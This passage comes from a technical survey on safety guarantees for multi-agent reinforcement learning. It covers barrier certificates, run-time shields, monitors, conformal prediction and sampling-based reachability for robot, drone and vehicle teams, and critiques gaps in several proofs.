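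Zhou and colleagues checked the conditions with the tool Marabou, dividing the problem into smaller queries for individual agents. They do not report how long any query took. For the platoon, they give only the total times listed in the section on symmetry, which combine training and verification, so the time spent on verification alone is unknown. They give no times for the robots.

The robots' certificates also lack the smoothness requirements of GCBF+, which matters in the robots' formation. Each robot senses others within 2 metres. In the intended formation, the leader and the last robot are exactly 2 metres apart, and so are the two robots between them. Even a tiny deviation can therefore add or remove a neighbour, so a barrier function could jump in the states where the robots should spend most of their time. The platoon avoids this problem because all its vehicles always share their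 states.

### Between the grid nodes

Zhou and colleagues want a guarantee for physics in continuous time, but Marabou checks single time steps of a neural network that imitates the physics. The conditions must therefore hold with a margin that covers both differences. For the barrier function, the margin is

½T(L_h L_x + L_ḣ)M + L_h ε̂

Here T is the length of a time step and M is the fastest rate at which the agent's state can change. L_h, L_x and L_ḣ are upper bounds on how steeply h, the motion and ḣ can vary. The last term accounts for the imitation error, where ε̂ is the largest difference between the true and the imitated physics on a grid of states.

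The proof then uses ε̂ as if it were the largest error at every state, but the assumptions don't bound the error between grid nodes. A network that matches the physics at all nodes but deviates between them has ε̂ = 0. With one variable, nodes 0.1 apart, and an error that can change by up to 10 per unit, the error could reach 0.5 halfway between two nodes. The theorem as stated therefore does not prove that the robots or the platoon are safe.

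The earlier work on string stability includes the missing term. It uses the error bound

ε̂ + ½(L_f + L_f̃)|Δ|

where |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell, and L_f and L_f̃ limit how steeply the true and the imitated physics can vary. No state is more than half a diagonal from a node, and the difference between the two models cannot change faster than L_f + L_f̃, so this bound holds everywhere. A program can bound L_f̃ from the network's weights, but L_f has to come from knowledge of the physics.

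Adding the same term for the robots could make the margin too large to satisfy. A robot that sees three others has 12 variables in its local model. If each variable ranges over 2 units, the grid spacing is 0.1, and L_f + L_f̃ is 2, the extra error is 0.35. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10³⁴ nodes. A grid with 30,000 nodes, the number of pairs in the initial training data, has only two or three values per variable.

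Two smaller errors also make the margin too small. The proof needs the combined rate of change of an agent and its neighbours, but the theorem uses only the agent's own. For four equally fast robots that all see each other, the combined rate is twice as large. The barrier function also depends on the neighbours' predicted states, but the margin omits the imitation errors in those states. A corrected margin would fix both errors, but the verifier would have to run again, and the certificates might no longer pass.

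In these two experiments the equations of motion are known, so it would be easier for a verifier to use them directly, which would remove the imitation error and the grid. The platoon's equations are linear. Each gap changes at the difference between two speeds, and each speed changes at the commanded acceleration. The robots' equations are nonlinear, but the verifier could enclose them between linear bounds, as Vertovec and colleagues do with other nonlinear physics.

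If the system's equations are unknown, a proof must also bound how much the barrier condition can change between sampled states. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled states as the corners of simplices and learns a barrier function that is linear on each simplex. The barrier condition must hold at every corner with a margin of b·L·c, where b limits the slope of the barrier function, L limits how steeply the dynamics can vary, and c is the simplex's diameter. With b = 2, L = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the margin is 0.3.

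This covers every state inside the simplex without a network that approximates the physics. However, it requires a known value of L, and Strong and colleagues demonstrated it only on systems with two state variables, fewer than each robot has.

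## What do shields guarantee by correcting actions at run time?

A *shield* is a run-time component that replaces an agent's action when it could lead to a violation. It checks each action the policy proposes against a list of safe actions for the current state. The list comes from a model of the agents' motion, so building it does not require analysing the policy's network. A correct shield therefore keeps any policy safe, however large its network, even while the policy is still learning.

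*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two shield designs. *Post-shielding* replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, and *pre-shielding* removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses.

### How to compute a shield

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) starts from two finite automata. One is a coarse model of how an observation, such as the distance between two agents, changes with the agents' joint action. The other records whether the team has violated the requirement. Together they form a game like the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but with finitely many states. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model permits, and then the agents, acting as one player, pick a joint action.

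A program solves the game by elimination:

1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form the *winning region*. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in this region. Each state in the region has at least one permitted action, so a team that starts there can stay there forever.

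Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it is one cell from the wall at a speed of 2, it hits the wall even if it slows to 1, so the first pass removes this state. If it is three cells from the wall at a speed of 3, it can avoid the wall on the next step by slowing to 2, but this takes it to the state already removed. The second pass therefore removes the three-cell state too. A filter that blocked only immediate collisions would have let the robot enter both states.

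A shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes every change that can really happen. The model can leave out much else, such as rewards and the exact map. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) report in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate ones.

Some shields also allow a small risk by design. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers single agents, shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed a few violations during training.

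### One shield for the team, or one per region

A *centralised shield* uses the joint state of all agents to check their joint action. The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. With five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on the grid maps in their experiments.

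Their alternative is a set of *factored shields*, each responsible for one region, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. An agent can cross a border only if the shield on each side permits it; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Each shield accounts for the possibility that a move will be blocked, so it doesn't let a second agent into a cell until the first has left. This works well if few agents meet in one region, since each shield can handle only a limited number at once. The shields also have to exchange their decisions at every step.

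The table compares the two designs on four maps by the average number of steps that two agents took to reach their targets after training.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Collisions without shield | Centralised | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

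Neither type of shield allowed any collisions. The centralised shield also shortened the routes on three maps, probably because the agents wasted less training on dangerous actions. Factored shields were slower than the centralised one on every map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute this partly to the delay when agents switch shields.

In two further tests, four agents with neural policies trained for 20,000 episodes. Without a shield, they collided about 207 times in one test and 14,419 times in the other. With factored shields they never collided, but they earned lower rewards in the second test. Heavier penalties for collisions could not replace a shield. On two of the maps, they led independent learners to stop pursuing their targets.

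### Two cars at a junction

Without communication, each agent has to pick a safe action before it knows what the others will do. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. A centralised shield permits three of the four joint actions:

| | Car 2 waits | Car 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Car 1 goes** | safe | collision |

Each car now has its own list of permitted actions. Either car can safely go if the other waits, but if "go" is on both lists, both cars may go at once. Every combination of actions from the two lists must therefore be safe, a property that Melcer and colleagues call *Cartesian*. At most one list can include "go", so at least one of the three safe joint actions is lost.

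If each car may use only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait, and neither ever crosses. Giving car 1 the right of way allows it to cross, but car 2 must still wait for car 1 to leave, and a badly trained policy might keep car 1 waiting forever. If the cars share a clock, the right of way can alternate between them at every step.

The loss grows with the number of cars. If ten cars meet at a junction that only one can cross at a time, a centralised shield permits 11 joint actions, because either all the cars wait or any one of the ten goes. Separate lists permit at most two, since only one car can have "go" on its list.

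### Splitting a finished shield

Melcer and colleagues split a centralised shield into one shield per agent. For each state, their algorithm starts with a single safe joint action, then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It keeps a new action only if every combination with the other agents' permitted actions is safe. At the junction, it might start with both cars waiting. It can then add "go" for car 1, after which it has to reject "go" for car 2. The order in which it tries the actions determines which car gets the right of way.

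Each local shield must also track its own internal state without observing the other agents' actions. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to determine the next state.

For two agents on a grid, the centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the split version permitted 22.07. The averages are close because they include many states where the agents are far apart and can move freely. The loss is larger near a junction. Computing the centralised shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

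Both kinds of shield prevented collisions, and the agents' returns were mostly similar under the two. The largest gap was on the Pentagon map with random starts, where agents earned 88.4 with the centralised shield and 80.3 with the split one. In a second task, the agents had momentum but could observe only their relative position. With random starts, unshielded agents committed about 116 violations in 100 test episodes and earned 33.2. Agents with split shields committed none and earned 80.5, because the shields computed the agents' momentum from changes in their positions.

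The method starts from a centralised shield, so it doesn't avoid the growth of the joint problem. For two agents on a grid, that shield had 71,130 states before simplification. Both agents must also base their shields on the same observation. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the idea to agents that observe different things.

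### Shields that rely on each other

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, do not compute a centralised shield. In their main example, nine controlled cars follow a leader, and each must keep a gap of between 0 and 200 metres to the car ahead. Each car observes only that gap and the speeds of the two cars.

Computing a separate shield for each car fails without assumptions about the other cars. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and a crash leaves both cars stationary, so its shield can't guarantee the gap to the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The last car needs no such assumption. Each shield relies only on the shields of the cars behind it, so the reasoning is not circular.

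For three cars, a centralised computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the largest permitted gap was reduced to 50 metres, the centralised computation took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine cars could use it because they are alike.

The goal was to minimise the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. The best shielded policy had a total of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. An unshielded neural policy trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, had a total of 16,854, or an average of about 19 metres. Its cars did this by driving so close together that they risked a crash. Part of the difference may come from the learning methods, because the shielded cars did not use neural networks.

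In a second example, ten connected chemical units had to avoid overflowing, and two of them also had to avoid running empty. To make separate shields possible, Brorholt and colleagues required that none of the ten run empty, a stricter condition than the original task. The shielded team still had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO. Computing its shields took less than a second.

A fixed order suits a platoon better than it suits drones that have to avoid each other. The circular contracts in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* need no order. At the junction, car 2 could promise to wait, which makes "go" safe for car 1. A program checks all the promises together before training starts. During training, a selection rule tries different approved contracts and favours those that earn the team the most reward. It changes contracts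 only between episodes, so the team stays safe throughout.

In one of the six benchmarks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the other two, the runner's shield has to allow for a door closing at any moment, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If the other two promise to stay on their plates, the runner can cross. In three of the benchmarks, including this one, no separate shields exist for the chosen requirement without such promises.

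All six benchmarks have only two or three controlled agents. The check covers the joint state of the team and the progress of every promise, so it grows with the team much as a centralised shield does. For the platoon benchmark, a search of 12,001 candidate contracts found 22 that passed.

### Safe but stuck

A shield can prevent every collision by making all agents wait. In the technical sense, a *deadlock* is a state with no permitted action, and a correctly computed winning region rules out such states. In the everyday sense, agents are deadlocked when they block each other, even if each is still permitted to wait. A shield for an avoid requirement does not rule out this second kind of deadlock.

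In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured both problems for agents that see only nearby cells and cannot communicate. They compared a cautious shield, which often forces agents to stay in place, with the most permissive one their method can produce. The agents chose at random among their permitted actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacle cells.

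| Agents | Range of sight (cells) | Shield | Collision | No safe action known | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The permissive shield is clearly better with two agents, but with three agents that see only one cell ahead, it often reaches a state where it can't identify any action as safe. This makes the zero in the collision column less reassuring, because a real robot would still have to act. Letting the agents see one cell further removes most of these failures.

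*CoSafe* (2026) shows the same trade-off in road traffic. It selects compatible paths for several automated vehicles and stops them all if it finds none. This prevents many collisions, but some vehicles get stuck because they are already too close together and its paths do not include reversing. When it intervenes, a cycle takes 80 milliseconds on average.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) limits over-caution by combining a worst-case filter with one based on how close the agents are. Each agent decides which to use without consulting the others. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers a limited number of steps.

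Another option is to use a filter only during training. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), policies were trained with a filter in teams of three, then run without it in teams of up to 20. Each agent's policy took 0.6 milliseconds per step regardless of team size, whereas the joint filter's computing time grew with the team. No episodes with up to eight agents ended in a collision, but 3.3% of those with 20 agents did. The filter's guarantee no longer holds once the filter is removed, so these collision rates are only test results.

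### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier certificate that nobody has managed to verify can still be useful if a monitor checks it where the system is about to go. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for certificates that are ReLU networks. Like a shield, their monitor does not need to know the policy, only the limits on its commands. At each step it works as follows:

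1. It encloses all states that the system could reach within a chosen lookahead time.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the check is complete.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the certificate is zero.
4. It checks the barrier conditions around that point, then on neighbouring parts of the boundary within the region. A ReLU network is linear on each part, so each check is a small set of linear inequalities.
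5. If a check fails, it raises a warning and can hand control to a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The warning has to come early enough for the fail-safe to act. Suppose the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 2 seconds. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and the next result may arrive another 0.1 seconds later, so each check must cover at least the next 2.2 seconds.

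The test system is a satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. It has six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. This average doesn't show that every check finishes in time, which the proof requires. Checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has more parts to examine.

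For one certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had found no answer after two hours. The monitor found violations of the certificate's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A violation counted if it was anywhere the satellite could have gone, so the satellite was not necessarily about to leave the safe region in those runs. A longer lookahead gives the fail-safe more time but also triggers it more often.

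ReBAR's online test for two agents similarly checks only the current situation, but it uses a danger zone computed in advance. Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a single controlled satellite. For a team, the region ahead would have to cover the joint state, and the fail-safe would have to be safe for the neighbours too, since a car that brakes hard when its own certificate fails may be hit by the car behind.

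## What can be guaranteed from sampled runs?

A shield needs a model of how the agents move, and a reachability proof also needs the policies' weights. If the policies are too large to analyse, or if only a simulator exists, one can still run the team many times and measure what happens. The simplest result, given in the first section, is an upper bound on the collision rate after many flights without a collision. Similar reasoning can also bound where the agents will be, or how far to trust a learned safety function.

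### Ranking the errors

*Conformal prediction* turns errors measured on sample runs into a bound for a new run. The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, uses separate runs for fitting a predictor and for measuring its errors. For a team of drones, it works as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the drones' paths from their starting states, then leave it unchanged.
2. Fly n further runs, the *calibration runs*, with the policies, starts and winds that the team will meet in operation.
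3. Give each run one *score*, such as the largest distance between any drone's predicted and actual position at any step.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the accepted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 runs and α = 1%, the rank is 99, so the threshold is the largest score. If that score is 40 centimetres, then with a probability of at least 99%, every drone in the next flight stays within 40 centimetres of its predicted path throughout. A program can draw a tube of that radius around each predicted path and check whether any two tubes come too close.

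The proof is by counting. When all 100 runs are ranked by score, the new run is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 1% chance of having the largest score. This holds for any network size and any error distribution, as long as the runs are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent flights under the same conditions are exchangeable, but the steps within one flight are not, because a drone that is off course at one step is usually still off course at the next. A flight therefore counts as one sample, however long it lasts.

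### What the 99% refers to

The 99% is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run, but an engineer normally calibrates once and keeps the result. The chance that none of 99 calibration runs falls in the worst 1% of flights is 0.99⁹⁹, about 37%. In that case the threshold is too low, and more than 1% of later flights will exceed it.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that limits this risk to a chosen δ. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate of the sets actually computed is at most α. This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) runs, which is 299 for a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

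A test of the rule used a linear system with five state variables and 100 calibration runs, with α and δ both set to 5%. The stricter rule takes the second-largest score as the threshold, while the ordinary rule takes the fifth-largest. In 1,000 repetitions with new calibration runs, the stricter threshold was too low 3.7% of the time and the ordinary one 44.2% of the time. The stricter guarantee made the final set 27% larger in volume with 100 runs, but only 3% larger with 5,000.

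Neither rule promises 99% for each starting state. All the failures could come from one corner of the starting set, where every flight fails.

### Scenario optimisation

*Scenario optimisation* chooses a shape instead of a threshold. It takes a family of shapes, such as boxes, and finds the smallest one that contains all the sampled states. A shape with more adjustable numbers can follow the samples more closely by chance, so it needs more of them. If the shape has d adjustable numbers and there are N samples, the probability that it misses more than a fraction ε of future runs is at most

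Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With one adjustable number, the sum is just (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the same 299 runs as before. A rectangle in the plane has four adjustable numbers and needs 773. A box around the joint state of six drones, with six variables each, has 72 and needs about 8,600.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) shows that finding a conformal threshold is a scenario problem with one adjustable number. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared the two methods on an oscillator with two state variables. The resulting sets were almost identical with 72,347 samples but visibly different with 1,047. For most purposes, they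 recommend scenario optimisation or the *holdout method*, which fixes a set first and then counts how many fresh runs leave it.

### How many runs a team needs

The rank in step 4 must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For a 1% failure rate, this gives 99 runs. The number of runs rises quickly if each agent has its own threshold. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*). Keeping the total for 50 agents at 1% therefore means allowing each threshold to fail in only 0.02% of runs, which takes 4,999 runs. Separate thresholds for each agent at each step require even more runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, warn that bounds built this way become too loose for practical use as the horizon grows.

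| What has to hold | Runs, on average | Runs, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole team, 1% failures | 99 | 299 |
| 50 agents with separate thresholds, 1% in total | 4,999 | 34,536 |
| 50 agents and 50 steps with separate thresholds, 1% in total | 249,999 | about 2.7 million |
| One score for the whole team, one failure in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

A single score, the maximum over all agents and steps, brings the number back to 99 for a team of any size, but one threshold then applies to every agent. If one drone's path can be predicted only to within 40 centimetres and the others' to within 5, every drone gets a 40-centimetre margin, which makes the other drones' sets much wider than necessary.

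Dividing each error by its typical size on the training runs reduces this problem. Huang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of each variable at each step. In a test where one variable was 20 times as noisy as the others, omitting this division made the final set's volume 554 times as large.

The last row of the table applies whichever score is chosen. A million one-minute flights would take almost two years, so that many flights are realistic only in simulation, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

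### Learned models with an error margin

Hashemi and colleagues introduced a widely used combination of sampling and reachability in 2023. A neural network learns to imitate the system from sampled runs. A verifier then computes the network's reachable set, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge it. According to *PCA-DDReach* (2025), the imitating network becomes large for long horizons, so only loose reachability methods can handle it. *PCA-DDReach* keeps the networks smaller by using principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data.

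In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), Ma, Kantaros and colleagues applied a similar combination to single agents with up to 72 dimensions and trained the policy to make the check easier. They calibrated on 1,000 runs and checked 2,000 new starting states. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other training methods had none beyond 20 steps.

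Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula gives a safety probability of only 83%, because the conformal step allows 10% failures and the limited number of starts reduces the guarantee further. The formula also assumes that the 90% conformal guarantee holds for each start, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starts. Subtracting 10 percentage points instead of multiplying by 0.9 would remove this assumption and lower the result only slightly when almost every start passes.

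### Vehicles outside the planner's control

In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) consider an automated vehicle among others that it does not control. A neural network predicts the steering and acceleration of each other vehicle, and calibration adds a margin to these predictions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then uses a car model with four state variables to turn the resulting ranges of steering and acceleration into regions of space. These regions include only positions that a car can physically reach, and the automated vehicle plans a path around them. They tested the method in simulations with recorded driving data and in an experiment with Boeing vehicles.

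To keep the total failure rate at γ, they allow each vehicle a rate of

α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N)

This formula assumes that the vehicles act independently of each other, given everything that has happened so far. Two drivers who both react to a siren that the predictor doesn't register would break the assumption. The formula is also only slightly better than the union bound γ/N, which doesn't need independence. For 50 agents and a total of 1%, the formula lowers the minimum in the table from 4,999 runs to 4,975.

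### Correcting a learned value function

The neural Hamilton-Jacobi solvers described earlier can classify some unsafe states as safe. Lin and Bansal use sampling to reduce these errors. They draw random states from the region that the learned value function marks as safe, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the collisions. If there are too many, they raise the threshold so that only states with a larger predicted margin count as safe.

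The main example has three cars that steer to avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 states sampled from the region classed as safe led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of that region is therefore collision-free.

An earlier version of the method accepted only regions in which no sample failed, so a few bad states could rule out a large region. Allowing some failures lets the designer accept a lower safety level in exchange for a larger region. When Lin and Bansal lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, the certified region grew from 56% to 81% of the state space. Retraining the value function on the simulated outcomes enlarged the region slightly, from 78.2% to 80% at a safety level of 99.99%. The improvement was most visible where the third car was between the other two.

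Dietrich and colleagues point out an error in the conformal version of this argument. Conformal prediction requires setting the failure rate α in advance, but Lin and Bansal derive it from the number of failures observed. A valid conformal argument has to cover every possible number of failures at once, which weakens the bound. In the oscillator test with 1,500 samples, this correction raised the certified failure rate from 2.26% to 2.80%. The figures for the three cars remain valid because the holdout method uses the same formula and allows failures to be counted afterwards.

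Choosing the best of many thresholds on the same samples would normally weaken the guarantee too, but for the certified regions Lin and Bansal allow a risk of only 10⁻¹⁶ that the bound is wrong. Trying a million thresholds would raise that risk to no more than 10⁻¹⁰.

The 99.979% applies to states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is a more serious limitation. Cars in traffic may be near the boundary of the safe region, where errors are most likely, much more often than the sampled states are. The three cars also cooperate, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

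Later papers use the same kind of correction. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies it to a new solver, and *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) applies it to policies that must be safe and also perform well. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) calibrates when a system should switch from its ordinary controller to the learned safe one.

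### Two robots with memory

A policy with memory may act differently in the same situation, depending on its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it carries from step to step to summarise past observations. Most possible hidden states never occur in operation, and a verifier that includes them reports many failures that cannot happen.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a method called RNN-ProVe. During training, it records which hidden states occur in which situations, and a second network learns to recognise them. To check a situation, RNN-ProVe draws random hidden states, keeps those the second network classifies as realistic, and counts how often the policy then chooses a forbidden action.

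RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 1.42% for a single agent on a small grid, where an exact list of the realistic hidden states was available. An exact method found 1.44%, and sampling without the second network gave 23.87%. On a larger grid, with a hidden state of 12 numbers, the exact method exceeded its 45-minute limit, while RNN-ProVe finished in a fraction of a second.

The multi-agent test has two robots that have to push a large box together. Each sees only the cell in front of it, and both must choose to push when they stand in front of the box. On a 10 × 10 grid, with 16 numbers in each hidden state, the estimated violation rate was 1.18%, with an error margin of 1.76 percentage points at 99% confidence. On a 20 × 20 grid, with 32 numbers, it was 1.73%, with a margin of 2.12 points. The margins are larger than the estimates, so the true rates could be as low as zero, or more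 than twice the estimates.

The margin for the larger grid may also be too small. For one of the robots, the second network was wrong in 0.77% of its validation cases. If it is wrong equally often on the million hidden states sampled, up to 7,700 of the 65,027 it accepted could be unrealistic, which is more than a tenth. The stated margin is based on such mistakes as a share of all the samples, but the violation rate is a share of only the accepted ones.

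The rate reported for a team is that of its worst agent. But the box fails to move if either robot fails to push, so the team's failure rate could be as high as the sum of the two robots' rates. RNN-ProVe also checks one decision at a time, with a separate hidden state for each robot, and doesn't follow the team through a run. It currently requires discrete states, observations and actions.

Measuring rare failures this way takes many samples. The number required comes from Hoeffding's inequality and grows with the inverse square of the error margin. Estimating a rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 2.6 million accepted samples. By contrast, 4,603 runs without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

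### When the team changes after calibration

All these guarantees assume that the calibration runs resemble the runs in operation. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, explicitly require every calibration run to come from the controller that the system will use, and they leave other cases to future work. This resemblance is harder to ensure for a team than for a single agent, because retraining one drone also changes how its neighbours move. Planning causes the same problem. If a car uses calibrated predictions of a pedestrian to choose a new path, the pedestrian may react to that path, and the predictions would then no longer apply.

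The failure rate can rise with team size even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a threshold calibrated with 8 drones fails in 1% of flights, and each drone is equally likely to exceed it, independently of the others. With 20 drones, the failure rate is then 2.5%. Crowding can raise it further, because drones in a larger team have to avoid each other more often. For example, the policies in the previous section that ran without their safety filter had collisions in teams of 20 but not in teams of up to eight.

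The simplest remedy is to recalibrate after every change. Simulating a few hundred flights takes little computation, but recalibration does not help if the agents keep learning during operation or if other people control some of them.

Huang and colleagues instead calibrate a quantity that hardly depends on the controller. Their reachable sets already account for every command within the limits, so calibration only has to cover the difference between the real motion and the model's prediction for the commands actually given. With an exact linear model, this difference comes entirely from noise. They compared their method with two that calibrate on the states, one with a model and one without. The table shows the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the computed sets, against a target of 95%.

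| Change after calibration | Prediction error | States, with model | States, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts only at the corners of the starting set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant commands | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The more robust sets had about six times the volume. Strictly, they also need an extra margin for model errors, and Huang and colleagues have not yet found a way to derive that margin from data.

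For a team, one could also let the neighbours' commands take any allowed value. The sets would then remain valid after a neighbour's policy changed, but they would be as wide as if nothing were known about that policy. If one instead treats the neighbours' behaviour as noise, retraining a neighbour changes the noise and the guarantee no longer holds.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, keep the predictions of other agents but add a margin for the change in the car's own policy. They divide the possible situations into regions and assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes only gradually within each one. If it changes by at most 10 percentage points per metre, the shift within a region measuring 0.3 metres from corner to corner is at most 3 points. Keeping the failure rate to 5%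 then requires a threshold that covers 98% of the calibration scores instead of 95%, which takes at least 49 samples per region. A cube of relative positions 6 metres wide contains almost 43,000 such regions and requires about 2.1 million samples, even without considering velocities.

In simulations with several pedestrians, the method succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weakest where behaviour switches abruptly, for example when a waiting pedestrian decides to cross. The pedestrians must also keep reacting the same way to the same situation, so the margin doesn't cover a neighbour with a new policy.

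*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) extends the method based on learned models with a similar safety margin. Any such margin requires deciding in advance how large a change to allow for.

*Adaptive* methods avoid this decision by adjusting the margin during operation. In Muthali and colleagues' version, each miss widens the range of predicted commands, and each correct prediction narrows it slightly. With a target miss rate of 5%, one miss widens the range as much as 19 correct predictions narrow it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) similarly uses observed errors to adjust when a learned safety filter takes over.

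Adaptive methods don't need exchangeable runs, but they control only the long-run share of misses. A method can meet a 5% limit on misses over an hour of driving even if all of them occur in the same three dangerous minutes. Wang and colleagues object that the margin widens only after errors have occurred, which is too late if behaviour changes suddenly.

An opponent that deliberately looks for weaknesses is the hardest case, because no sample of its past behaviour is representative. In the ConDR tests described earlier, a learned pursuer caused more than three times as many collisions as a simple one, so a threshold calibrated on the simple pursuer would be wrong for the learned one. Against such an opponent, the proof has to allow every physically possible move, as in a Hamilton-Jacobi game, and sampling can cover only what the opponent does not control, such as the wind.

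## Can a team be checked against requirements richer than avoiding a collision?

Collision avoidance only requires that no state is bad, so each state can be checked on its own. Many team tasks, such as patrolling an area in turns or replacing a drone that fails, also depend on order and repetition. *Temporal logic* expresses these tasks as formulas that software can check.

### Two requirements as formulas

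*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes individual runs. It adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The formula □p means p holds now and at every later step, and ◇p means p holds now or at some later step.

Suppose three drones patrol three areas from a common base. "Every drone keeps returning to base" becomes

□◇base₁ ∧ □◇base₂ ∧ □◇base₃

where base₁ means that drone 1 is at the base. The order of the operators matters. ◇□base₁ means that drone 1 eventually reaches the base and never leaves again, which would end its patrol.

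"If drone 1 fails, another takes its area" becomes

□(fail₁ → ◇(cover₂ ∨ cover₃))

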